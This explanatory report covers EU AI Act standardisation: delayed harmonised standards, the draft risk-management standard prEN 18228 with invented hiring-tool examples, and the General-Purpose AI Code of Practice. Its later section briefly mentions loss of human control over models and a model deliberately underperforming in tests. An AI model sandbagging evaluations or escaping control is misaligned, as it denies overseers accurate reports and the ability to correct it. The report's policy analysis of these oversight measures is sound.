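The Commission plans to use its own staff and a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the final assessment. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the manufacturer's competence or resources. This last criterion fits a physical product such as a toy better than a quality management system, which concerns how a company works.

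Legal alignment can be hard to separate from technical content. If a draft standard required developers of hiring tools to check for bias against women but not against disabled applicants, the Commission could object that the draft falls short of the Act. It would have a weaker case against a draft that set the number of test applications at 100 instead of 1,000, because this looks like a technical choice. Yet the smaller sample would make systems just below the pass level more likely to pass, without any change to the legal wording.

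The Commission has more influence than its formal powers suggest, because JTC 21 knows the Commission can refuse to cite a standard the committee has written. But refusing would leave companies without a standard after years of work, and the Commission would be partly to blame for the delay. The European Parliament and member states can also object, though only after the Commission has cited the standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

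### Missed deadlines

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. JTC 21 could therefore start early, but it had to draft standards for a text that was still changing. The deadline was April 2025.

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials, including some from its Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the drafts with the checklist that the Commission plans to use for the final assessment. According to the Commission, the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Standards on ten related topics can fail to fit together if, for example, the accuracy standard leaves the choice of metric to the risk management standard, and the risk management standard leaves it to the accuracy standard. A provider could then follow both and still not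 know what to measure.

CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. In June 2025, the Commission revised its request to match the final Act and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that, under the proposal, providers would have to apply the rules only once standards and other support tools were in place.

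The final law sets fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is dated July 8, 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, and entered into force on July 27, six days before the original start date. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027, a delay of sixteen months, for AI in the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

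The regulation's recitals cite the late standards as part of the reason, saying these made compliance more burdensome than expected. The recitals also cite member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires. Even if every standard had been ready, some providers might have had trouble finding an outside body to assess their systems.

There was a reasonable case for waiting. Without standards, a small company would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and a court might have disagreed years later. But the postponement leaves job applicants and borrowers, whom the Act protects, without these safeguards for another sixteen months. Some of the effect will last longer, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.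 A later start therefore exempts more systems.

Under the final text, the duties begin on fixed dates, whether or not JTC 21 has finished the standards. This is an improvement on the Commission's proposal. If the start date had depended on the standards, JTC 21, which includes experts from regulated companies, would have had some control over when the law began to apply to those companies.

The remaining standards may not be ready when the duties for high-risk AI begin on December 2, 2027. As of October 2026 they were still in development, including the one on risk management, according to European Parliament Research. EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months from the start of its public enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a standard would have to enter its enquiry by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by the date the duties begin, and companies would then have no time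 to adapt. Skipping the final vote would shorten the process somewhat.

The Commission has also proposed changes to the standard-setting system. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported in October that the proposals aim to speed up the process and give smaller companies more of a voice in it. They would first have to go through the EU's legislative process, so they will probably come too late for most of the first AI standards.

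### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, already described a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. Companies can hire an auditor to certify that they follow it. The EU generally prefers to adopt international standards where they fit, and adopting this one would have saved JTC 21 much of the work on quality management.

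The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and decided that it did not meet the AI Act's requirements for quality management in Article 17. It found "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and in what their management systems are for. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which management standards usually apply to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act uses the product-safety definition, which is based on harm.

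The two definitions can lead a company to set different priorities. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects one disabled applicant in twenty, a company that focuses mainly on its own objectives might rank the problem low, because few of those applicants will complain and most clients won't notice. Under the Act's definition, the rejections count as harm whether or not they affect the company.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems may affect individuals and society. A company certified under it has probably done much of the work that Article 17 requires. Still, the Commission's decision seems right, because the presumption of conformity would have given companies legal protection for following a standard under which they set their own objectives. A company could meet those objectives without complying with the Act.

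Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers to have written procedures for tasks such as design control, testing, data management, risk management and incident reporting, and to state which staff are responsible for them. EN 18286 sets out how to build and maintain a quality management system that covers these duties. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes the standard as turning legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify.

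The quality management standard covers one of the ten areas in the Commission's request and consists mostly of process requirements, so CEN-CENELEC exaggerated when it announced in July that the standard "changes everything". An assessor can use it to check whether the maker of a hiring tool has a testing procedure and follows it. To learn how well the tool must perform in those tests, the assessor would need the standards on accuracy and risk management.

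### Alternatives to standards

If the standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission may adopt them if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, deliver a standard that does not match the request, or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. It may do so only if no suitable standard has already been cited or is expected within a reasonable time. Once the Commission cites a standard covering the same requirements, it must repeal the specifications.

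The missed deadlines of 2025 appear to satisfy the first condition. The second is more debatable, because the Commission could reasonably say that it expected the standards soon. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

A clear advantage of common specifications over standards is that a public institution would be responsible for the technical content. If they set a maximum error rate for hiring tools, applicants would know whom to blame for it, and member state representatives would have voted on it. But the Commission has far fewer specialists to call on than industry does. Specifications written in a hurry could be worse than a late standard, and companies that had adapted to them might have to adapt again when the standard arrived.

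The Commission can also issue guidelines, and it told the Ombudsman that these might fill gaps left by the delay. Guidelines are quicker to write than standards but give no presumption of conformity. So far they have helped more with scope than with testing. *EU AI Act* (2026), a June note from the law firm Arthur Cox, describes draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

A provider may also justify its own methods instead of applying harmonised standards. The technical documentation that the Act requires for every high-risk system must then describe in detail how the provider met the requirements. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, could choose its own measure of bias, explain why it fits, and record the results. This option keeps the standards voluntary and leaves room for better methods than those the committee agreed on. But the provider learns whether an authority accepts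 its reasoning only after it has done the work, and a large firm with its own lawyers can handle that uncertainty more easily than a small one.

| Route | Who writes the technical detail | Presumption of conformity | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | JTC 21, subject to Commission assessment | Yes, once cited | One cited, on quality management |
| Common specifications | Commission, with a vote by member states | Yes | None planned when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman |
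| Guidelines | Commission | No | Draft on high-risk classification in June |
| Own justification | Provider | No | Open to any provider |

### Who assesses the system before sale

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, the provider does this itself. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, reviews its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The same applies to AI used in education, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts, unless the system is biometric.

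Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, follow a stricter rule. The provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products, must assess it. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body.

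For biometric systems, the availability of cited standards affects who checks compliance as well as how easily the provider can prove it. As of October 2026, no standards had been cited for accuracy, robustness or the Act's other requirements for the system itself. If that were still true in December 2027, and the Commission had adopted no common specifications, every provider of a high-risk biometric system would need an outside assessment. Providers of hiring tools could continue to assess their own compliance, with or without standards.

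AI in a regulated product follows that product's assessment procedure. It generally counts as high-risk only if the procedure involves an outside body, as it does for software that helps doctors diagnose cancer. The same body then checks the AI requirements too. The 2026 regulation narrowed this category by restricting what counts as a safety component. AI whose only purpose in a product is to optimise performance or add convenience no longer qualifies, even if the product needs an outside assessment.

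Annex VII of the Act sets out how an outside assessor, called a notified body, assesses a biometric system. According to the copy on Springlex, the provider submits documents on every part of its quality management system and explains how it will keep that system effective. It must also declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, so it cannot try several at once and keep the most favourable answer. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17. It also examines the technical documentation and can demand further tests, or carry them out itself, if the provider's tests are inadequate.

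An outside assessor is more independent than the provider, but it also needs specific criteria to check against. Without a standard on accuracy, it would have to judge the provider's chosen metrics against the Act's general wording, and two assessors might reach different conclusions about the same face recognition system.

The usual objection to self-assessment is that companies have an interest in passing their own products. The Act's recitals justify it as a starting point because product certifiers have little experience with risks of this kind. That was a fair description when the Act was passed, and the shortage of assessment arrangements in 2026 suggests that it still is. This justification should weaken as notified bodies gain experience with biometric systems and medical software. The Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other listed uses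 without a new law.

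## Who sets the acceptable level of risk for high-risk AI in the EU?

Most providers of high-risk AI in the EU's listed sensitive uses will assess their own systems, so they will also decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires that this risk "is judged to be acceptable", a phrase that doesn't specify who judges the risk or what level is acceptable.

prEN 18228, the draft risk management standard that CEN and CENELEC released for comment in May 2026, fills only one of the two gaps. Providers must write their own objective criteria for acceptability, and CEN-CENELEC state in the scope that the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

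### What Article 9 requires

Under Article 9, the provider repeats a cycle of steps throughout a system's life. It identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimates how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. It adds any risks found after sale and adopts measures against them. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, the maker of a hiring tool must deal with a biased model, but probably not with an employer's decision to dismiss its human recruiters.

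The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and then give users of the system information and training. The provider therefore cannot rely on a warning in the manual instead of fixing a flaw that engineers could remove. Finally, the provider must judge the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system.

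The risk management duty in Article 9 is also supposed to cover risks that the Act's other requirements miss. For example, a hiring tool could meet the requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight and still treat some applicants badly.

Providers also choose the "probabilistic thresholds" for their tests, though the European Commission's text of Article 9(8) requires them to do so in advance. This stops a provider from lowering a threshold after seeing poor results, but not from choosing a lenient one at the start.

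### Where the draft stands

JTC 21 finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). A revised scope was still awaiting approval. The newsletter described the draft as providing methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve "an acceptable level of risk". The scope published in May does not mention such methods. This may be only a change of wording, because a method for checking whether measures achieve a level of risk need not specify that level.

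National standards organisations began collecting comments in May. Sweden's SIS (2026) accepted them until July 1 and Finland's SFS (2026) until July 9. The German enquiry ran from September 11 to November 11. It is unclear how the national organisations voted.

The catalogue lists March 30, 2027 as the draft's publication date. That would miss the target of having the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026, set in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The Commission cited the quality management standard about three months after publication. If it takes as long to cite this one, providers will have about five months to adapt before the duties begin on December 2, 2027.

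The text could still change substantially. ETUC reported that the quality management draft failed to win enough national support at its enquiry and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC published the finished standard less than six months later.

Anyone can read the contents list, introduction, scope and many of the definitions of CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18228, for free. Reading the rest requires buying the draft, which costs at least €173.40 from DIN, the German standards organisation. The free parts show that the draft has about two pages on setting criteria for each residual risk, but not what those pages require. The headings also show the order of the steps, most of which match an older standard whose workings are well known.

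### The medical device model

That older standard is ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. The AI draft's sentence about not specifying acceptable risk levels repeats it almost word for word, replacing "manufacturers" with "providers". Both documents have headings for management responsibilities, competence of personnel, a risk management plan and file, risk analysis, evaluation, control, overall residual risk, a final review and follow-up after sale.

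In ISO 14971, top management writes a policy that staff use to set the criteria for acceptable risk for a particular device. The policy might require staff to consult regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and the concerns of patients. The AI draft has a heading for the same kind of policy under "management responsibilities", and it defines top management as the people who direct the provider at the highest level. So the senior managers of the company selling the system seem to set the acceptable level of risk.

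The AI draft has no counterpart to ISO 14971's heading on benefit–risk analysis. Under ISO 14971, when a device's remaining risk exceeds the manufacturer's criteria and further reduction is impractical, the manufacturer can still sell the device if this analysis shows, with evidence, that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. The AI draft may deal with this under another heading, but there is a good reason to leave it out. Whereas a patient with an artificial heart valve gets the benefit as well as the risk, a hiring tool mostly benefits the employer and leaves applicants with the risk of being wrongly rejected.

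Medical device makers also have more help in choosing acceptable levels of risk. IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, limits the current that may leak through a part connected directly to the heart to 10 microamperes in normal use. A manufacturer that meets a limit like this can usually treat that risk as acceptable unless it has evidence to the contrary. An independent body also examines most of the riskier devices before sale.

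Hiring tools have no such limits and need no outside assessment, so the same procedure leaves far more for the company to decide. JTC 21 is writing separate standards on bias and on accuracy and robustness, which might eventually supply some limits. However, the only other standard that prEN 18228 incorporates into its own requirements covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also lists a planned checklist for AI risk management, but it would be a technical report and therefore not binding.

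### An invented hiring tool

Suppose a company called Alder sells a tool that screens job applications. Alder, its tool and all the numbers here are invented. Each year, employers use the tool on 40,000 qualified applicants, 2,000 of whom have a gap in their employment history because of illness or disability. The table follows the order of the draft's headings, and the actions in it are examples of what a company might do under ISO 14971.

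| Step in the draft | What Alder does |
|---|---|
| Policy for the criteria | Management decides that staff must compare groups of applicants |
| Criteria for each residual risk | The rate of wrongful rejection may differ between groups by at most 5 percentage points |
| Criteria for overall residual risk | The tool may wrongly reject at most 5% of all qualified applicants |
| Risk identification | Staff find that the tool treats employment gaps as a sign of poor performance |
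| Risk estimation | The tool wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants with gaps (240 people) and 5% of the others (1,900) |
| Risk evaluation | The difference is 7 points, which exceeds the limit |
| Testing | Staff plan tests of possible fixes, using the same measures |
| Risk control | Engineers remove employment gaps from the tool's inputs, and recruiters review borderline rejections |
| Residual risk evaluation | The rates fall to 7% (140 people) and 4% (1,520), a difference of 3 points, which passes |
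| Overall residual risk | The tool wrongly rejects 1,660 of 40,000 people, or 4.15%, which passes |
| Review | Management approves the release |

Alder also has to estimate severity. It might rate a wrongful rejection as moderate because the applicant can apply elsewhere, but someone who has been out of work for a year could reasonably disagree. The draft's definition of a vulnerable group can include people whose livelihood depends on an AI system's decisions, and it mentions job loss as one circumstance that can make someone vulnerable.

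The overall figure can hide a serious problem for a few people. Suppose 150 of the applicants with gaps are also over 55, and the tool wrongly rejects 18 of them, or 12 percent. Those 18 make up about 1 percent of all wrongful rejections, so they would barely affect the result under Alder's overall criterion. A company that cared about overlapping disadvantages would need a separate criterion for them, and would have to think of it before testing.

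### Opposite decisions from the same results

A second invented company, Birch, sells an identical tool and gets identical test results. Its management requires instead that no group's rate of wrongful rejection be more than 1.25 times that of other applicants. The rate is 7 percent for applicants with gaps and 4 percent for the others, a ratio of 1.75, so Birch cannot release the tool. To pass, it would have to reduce wrongful rejections among applicants with gaps from 140 to 100.

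Both companies set numerical criteria in advance, tested against them, reduced the risk and applied the result honestly. Anyone with the test data could check their arithmetic. As far as the headings show, both followed the procedure, but only Alder's tool is used on applicants with gaps.

Birch's criterion is not always stricter than Alder's. If an engineer changed the tool so that it wrongly rejected 5.6 percent of applicants without gaps, the ratio would fall to exactly 1.25 and Birch could release the tool, even though 608 more qualified people a year would be wrongly rejected. Alder would block it because the overall rate would rise to 5.67 percent.

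A third company could use a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a sign of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. In Alder's final test, the selection rates for qualified applicants were 93 percent in one group and 96 percent in the other. The first rate is 97 percent of the second, so the tool passes easily. EU equality law has no equivalent number that the three companies could use to decide which measure to apply.

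Whether the tool passes also depends on the size of the test. Suppose it wrongly rejected 14 of 200 test applicants with gaps and 80 of 2,000 without. The measured difference is 3 points. But if Alder wanted 95 percent confidence that the true difference was within its limit, it would have to allow for a difference of about 6 points, and the tool would fail. With 1,000 test applicants with gaps and the same error rates, that figure drops to about 4.5 points and the tool passes. "Probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9(8) could refer to error rates, confidence levels or both, and the Act does not require a particular sample size.

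### When the harm is to fundamental rights

The invented example treats discrimination as something a company can count, like injuries. This matches the draft's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The standard definition of harm in product safety covers injury and damage to property or the environment. CEN-CENELEC added "interference with fundamental rights" for the AI draft, which fits poorly with the rest of the method.

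Under the draft's definitions, an interference does not require any loss. A stranger who reads someone's personal data without consent interferes with their privacy, even if nothing else happens and they never find out. A hiring tool that infers from a CV that an applicant is pregnant could therefore cause harm in this sense even if she gets the job. If the tool makes such inferences about every applicant, the probability of interference is close to 100 percent, and the estimate of risk depends almost entirely on severity. According to a note in the draft, severity need not be a number.

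The draft also separates absolute rights from qualified rights. Nobody may ever limit an absolute right, and the usual example is the ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. For an AI system used in migration or policing, the only acceptable rate of such treatment is zero, and testing cannot prove a rate of zero. A system that causes no violations in 1,000 independent test cases could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The provider can rule out designs that obviously threaten the right but cannot use a threshold to show the remaining risk is acceptable.

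The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights permits interference with qualified rights, such as privacy, if the interference has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. Whether an interference is lawful therefore depends on the reasons for it and the alternatives to it, as well as its size. Equality law works in a similar way when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a group. A tool with a 3-point difference between groups might be unlawful if an equally useful tool had a 1-point difference, while a tool with a 4-point difference might be lawful if nothing better existed. A score based on probability and severity would rate the 4-point tool as riskier, even if it were the lawful one.

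Legal duties can also depend on who uses the system, because some rights bind only public authorities, while others, such as protection from discrimination at work, also bind private companies. A city council and a private firm might therefore owe applicants different duties when they use the same tool, and the provider has to write criteria that suit both.

Annex C of the draft deals with these problems. According to the fuller contents list in DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), it covers who must respect fundamental rights, how far the protection of a right extends, and how to assess the extent of an interference. This suggests the drafters saw that rights need different treatment from injuries. But Annex C is informative, as is Annex D, on the evidence for a provider's criteria. In a European standard, informative annexes offer guidance and contain no requirements.

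Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue in *The EU AI Act: Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights* (2025) that product safety law and fundamental rights law follow different logics and combine poorly. Still, human rights specialists do use severity and likelihood in practice. According to ETUC, a guide from the Danish Institute for Human Rights and a partner organisation tells companies and public bodies to consider both before using an AI system, and to involve the people it may affect.

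Scoring can help an organisation decide which problems to examine first. It is much less suited to deciding whether an interference may go ahead, because that decision depends on reasons and alternatives that the score leaves out.

### The draft against the Commission's checklist

Before the Commission cites a standard, it checks whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce the tests. The testing part of prEN 18228 could do well on reproducibility, because once Alder has fixed its measures and its sample, another laboratory should get roughly the same 7 percent and 4 percent. The acceptance decision does worse, because Alder and Birch reach opposite answers from the same results.

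Requiring evidence and written reasons would still leave providers a choice of criteria, since both invented companies could give respectable reasons for theirs. JTC 21 could reply that a choice justified in this way is not arbitrary. That is partly right, because the procedure should stop a company from picking a number at random, and it creates a record that an authority can question.

Another item on the checklist conflicts with this. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that standards should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. If JTC 21 wrote that a hiring tool may wrongly reject disabled applicants up to 1.25 times as often as others, it would come close to deciding how much discrimination the law allows. The drafters therefore risk criticism whether they set the level or leave it open. Leaving it open is the safer choice for a private committee, and probably the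 correct one for rights that courts interpret.

The draft's sections on management responsibilities and "Competence of personnel" also fit poorly with the checklist's rule that requirements should concern the product, not the company. But the Commission has already cited the quality management standard, so it evidently doesn't apply that rule strictly.

The Commission could therefore cite prEN 18228 without insisting on a numerical level. The presumption of conformity would then require an authority that thought Alder's limit too generous to show why. The authority could point to the draft's definition of acceptable risk, which refers to "the current values of society", but it would need evidence of what those values imply about rejecting disabled applicants.

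### Should providers decide?

Since the AI Act was a proposal, legal scholars have disagreed about who sets the acceptable level of risk. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that the law should constrain judgments about which risks are acceptable, partly through considerations of reasonableness. Parliament had proposed that residual risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable and that providers tell the companies using their systems how they had reached that judgment.

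The final Act adopted only some of this. Providers must now reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible", where the Commission's proposal said "as far as possible", and judge the "relevant" residual risk instead of "any" residual risk. Both changes make the duty more workable. But the Act left out the word "reasonably" from the decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, along with the duty to pass on the reasoning. A reasonableness test would have given a court a familiar way to ask whether Alder had ignored a cheap improvement, though it would not have given Alder a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

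*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that standards bodies would lack democratic legitimacy if they answered hard ethical questions themselves, and that AI developers would have to answer them if the standards covered only what everyone already agreed on. The scope of prEN 18228 largely supports the second prediction. The paper proposes that standards require minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people with more legitimacy could answer those questions locally.

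In the hiring example, publishing the rates of 7 percent and 4 percent would let an employer compare tools and a works council object to one. The Act requires instructions for use to include a system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups, so employers may learn the rates. But applicants have no general right to see them, and the Act doesn't require a provider to publish its acceptability criteria. Even with disclosure, employers may care more about the price of a tool than about the 140 applicants it wrongly turns away.

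The main argument for letting providers set the level is that no single level could fit every use. The Act covers exam marking, credit scoring, border control and many other activities, and an error rate that is tolerable in a first screening of CVs could be disastrous in an asylum case. Providers also know their own systems best, and a fixed number could give them a reason to stop improving those systems once they reached it.

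This defence is a reason not to set a universal number, but it doesn't rule out separate levels for separate uses. Medical devices as a group have no single limit either, but electrical equipment for the heart has one for leakage current. The introduction to prEN 18228 allows for this by noting that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems. A standard for hiring tools could specify the groups to compare, the measure and the minimum sample, even if it did not set the acceptable level. Such a standard would have forced Alder and Birch to report comparable results.

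Equality law will apply whatever the standard contains. A disabled applicant can bring a discrimination claim against the employer, and Alder's judgment that the risk was acceptable would probably be no defence. But the applicant would first have to suspect that the tool caused the rejection, and could bring the claim only after being rejected. Article 9 is supposed to prevent that harm before the tool goes on sale. At that stage, the Act requires only the provider to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

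## Who sets the acceptable level of risk for the most capable AI models in the EU?

A company that builds a hiring tool on a large language model must manage the tool's risks under Article 9, but the model falls under a separate part of the AI Act. Under the Act, the most capable models are general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises their providers directly.

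Article 55 requires these providers to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. A systemic risk, such as help with building biological weapons, is one that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely.

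Each company sets its own acceptable level of risk under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which is voluntary. Under the code, a company must find a model's remaining risk acceptable before releasing it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to mitigate risk but doesn't mention acceptable risk, so taken alone, the duty could mean reducing a risk a little or a lot.

### Which models the duties cover

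The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of Korea's threshold. A provider whose model exceeds that threshold must notify the Commission. A provider that thinks its model is an exception has to persuade the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

In July 2025 the threshold captured every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). In a statement issued with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the code wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers would be covered, but that some estimates put hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold or adding criteria based on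 what models can do.

The chapter eases this problem by exempting some models from parts of the process, such as outside evaluation, if they are no riskier than an earlier model that counts as safe. This mostly helps companies with several models of their own, because a provider must know the earlier model's design in detail to make the comparison.

### A code in place of a standard

European Parliament Research reported that, as of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The Commission describes codes of practice as similar to standards, but only standards give a presumption of conformity. A provider can use the code to show how it complies with Article 55, and the Commission must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine.

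Companies that don't sign the code must show in some other adequate way that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Unlike a standard, the code was written by independent experts appointed by the Commission. According to AI Frontiers, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the safety chapter, with six vice-chairs. The experts took nine months and published several drafts. They collected comments through a survey, working groups and separate workshops for model providers, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The regulated companies could comment in their own workshops, but they did not write the text or vote on it.

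Companies also influenced the code through their existing practices, which much of it builds on. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities, and this approach became the code's main method for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's measures with companies' existing practices.

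### Identifying and estimating the risks

Each signatory writes a safety framework, a document that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It then goes through the process in the Safety and Security chapter for each model, at least once before release.

The provider starts by identifying risks. Every signatory must assess four: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also consider other possible risks, including discrimination, threats to privacy and concentration of power, but it decides which of these are systemic. A company could reasonably conclude that discrimination, though serious, is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, since much simpler programs discriminate too, and then leave it out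 of the rest of the process.

The provider next analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how the harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity. Under the chapter, testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, with at least as much skill as a likely attacker would have, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They should also have enough time, and the chapter gives 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

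It sets much looser requirements for the estimates they produce. A provider may express a risk as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or as a single word such as "moderate". Two companies that both report a moderate risk may have very different numbers in mind, or none.

### Risk tiers and safety margins

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a provider divides it into tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current abilities. In its framework, the provider describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. The provider must use tiers for the four listed risks, but may use different criteria for any other risk that tiers don't suit.

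The provider must also justify its tiers and add a safety margin. The margin must allow for mistakes in testing, improvements in the model after the test, and safeguards that fail or are bypassed. The chapter does not specify how large the margin should be.

Suppose an invented company, Cedar, says its model reaches a risk tier when at least half of untrained volunteers can complete a harmless laboratory task with its help. The task stands in for part of the work of making a weapon. In a trial, 42 of 100 volunteers succeed. With a margin of five percentage points, Cedar would act at 45 percent, so it could release the model without further safeguards. With a margin of ten points, it would act at 40 percent, so it would need further safeguards. The larger margin is easier to defend because, with only 100 volunteers, the true rate could be as high as about 52 percent. But the chapter's wording,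 "appropriate for the systemic risk", doesn't clearly rule out the smaller margin.

When a model reaches a tier, the company must add the safeguards it has planned and then judge whether they are good enough, including against people who try to defeat them. Reaching a tier does not in itself make a risk unacceptable.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies set the acceptable level of risk themselves, but argues that setting it in advance keeps them from adjusting it just before a release. This protection is limited, because the chapter tells companies to update their frameworks as their models and the state of the art change. A company's framework does not need internal approval until two weeks before a new model goes on sale, so the company could see poor test results, change its risk tiers and still meet that deadline. It would have to record how and why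 it made the change and send the new version to the AI Office, so doing this blatantly would be risky.

### The decision to proceed

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This rule is stricter than Article 9 in one respect, because it can stop a company from training a model further as well as from selling it.

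The chapter somewhat influences who makes the judgment inside the company. A company can satisfy the chapter's rules on responsibility by, among other things, having a board committee oversee systemic risk and having an executive who does not also run research or product development monitor it. These rules should make it harder for the people with the most to gain from a release to approve it alone, although everyone involved still works for or oversees the company.

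Outside evaluators who don't depend on the company financially or operationally must also test the model, unless the company searches early and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The company chooses the evaluators, gives them access and interprets their findings. It must tell the AI Office whether and how those findings affected its decision, but it doesn't need the evaluators' consent to go ahead.

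Finally, the provider sends the AI Office a model report containing the test results, a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, but the AI Office can allow 15 more business days if the provider sends a shorter version first. The AI Office does not have to approve the argument. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

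| Step | What the code fixes | What the company fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Four risks that everyone must assess | Which other risks are systemic |
| Analysis | State-of-the-art tests; an estimate of probability and severity | The tests and the form of the estimate |
| Risk tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, at least one not yet reached | Where each tier begins |
| Safety margin | The kinds of uncertainty it must cover | Its size |
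| Safeguards | They must withstand attempts to defeat them | Which ones, and how strong is strong enough |
| Decision | No going ahead unless the risks are acceptable | The judgment that they are |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | The evaluators and the weight of their findings |
| Model report | Contents and deadline | The argument for acceptability |

### What companies wrote about biological weapons

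METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a template for a safety framework based mainly on the code. It contains example wording and placeholders for the parts a company must supply. Companies filled such gaps differently in the frameworks they had in force in 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, compared several of these frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, with the code's rules on decision-making. All three companies have a criterion for biological weapons.

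| Framework | Criterion | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | The model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use such weapons | Stricter safeguards against misuse and theft |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | The model could give such people meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release |
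| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | The model meets the criterion for release |

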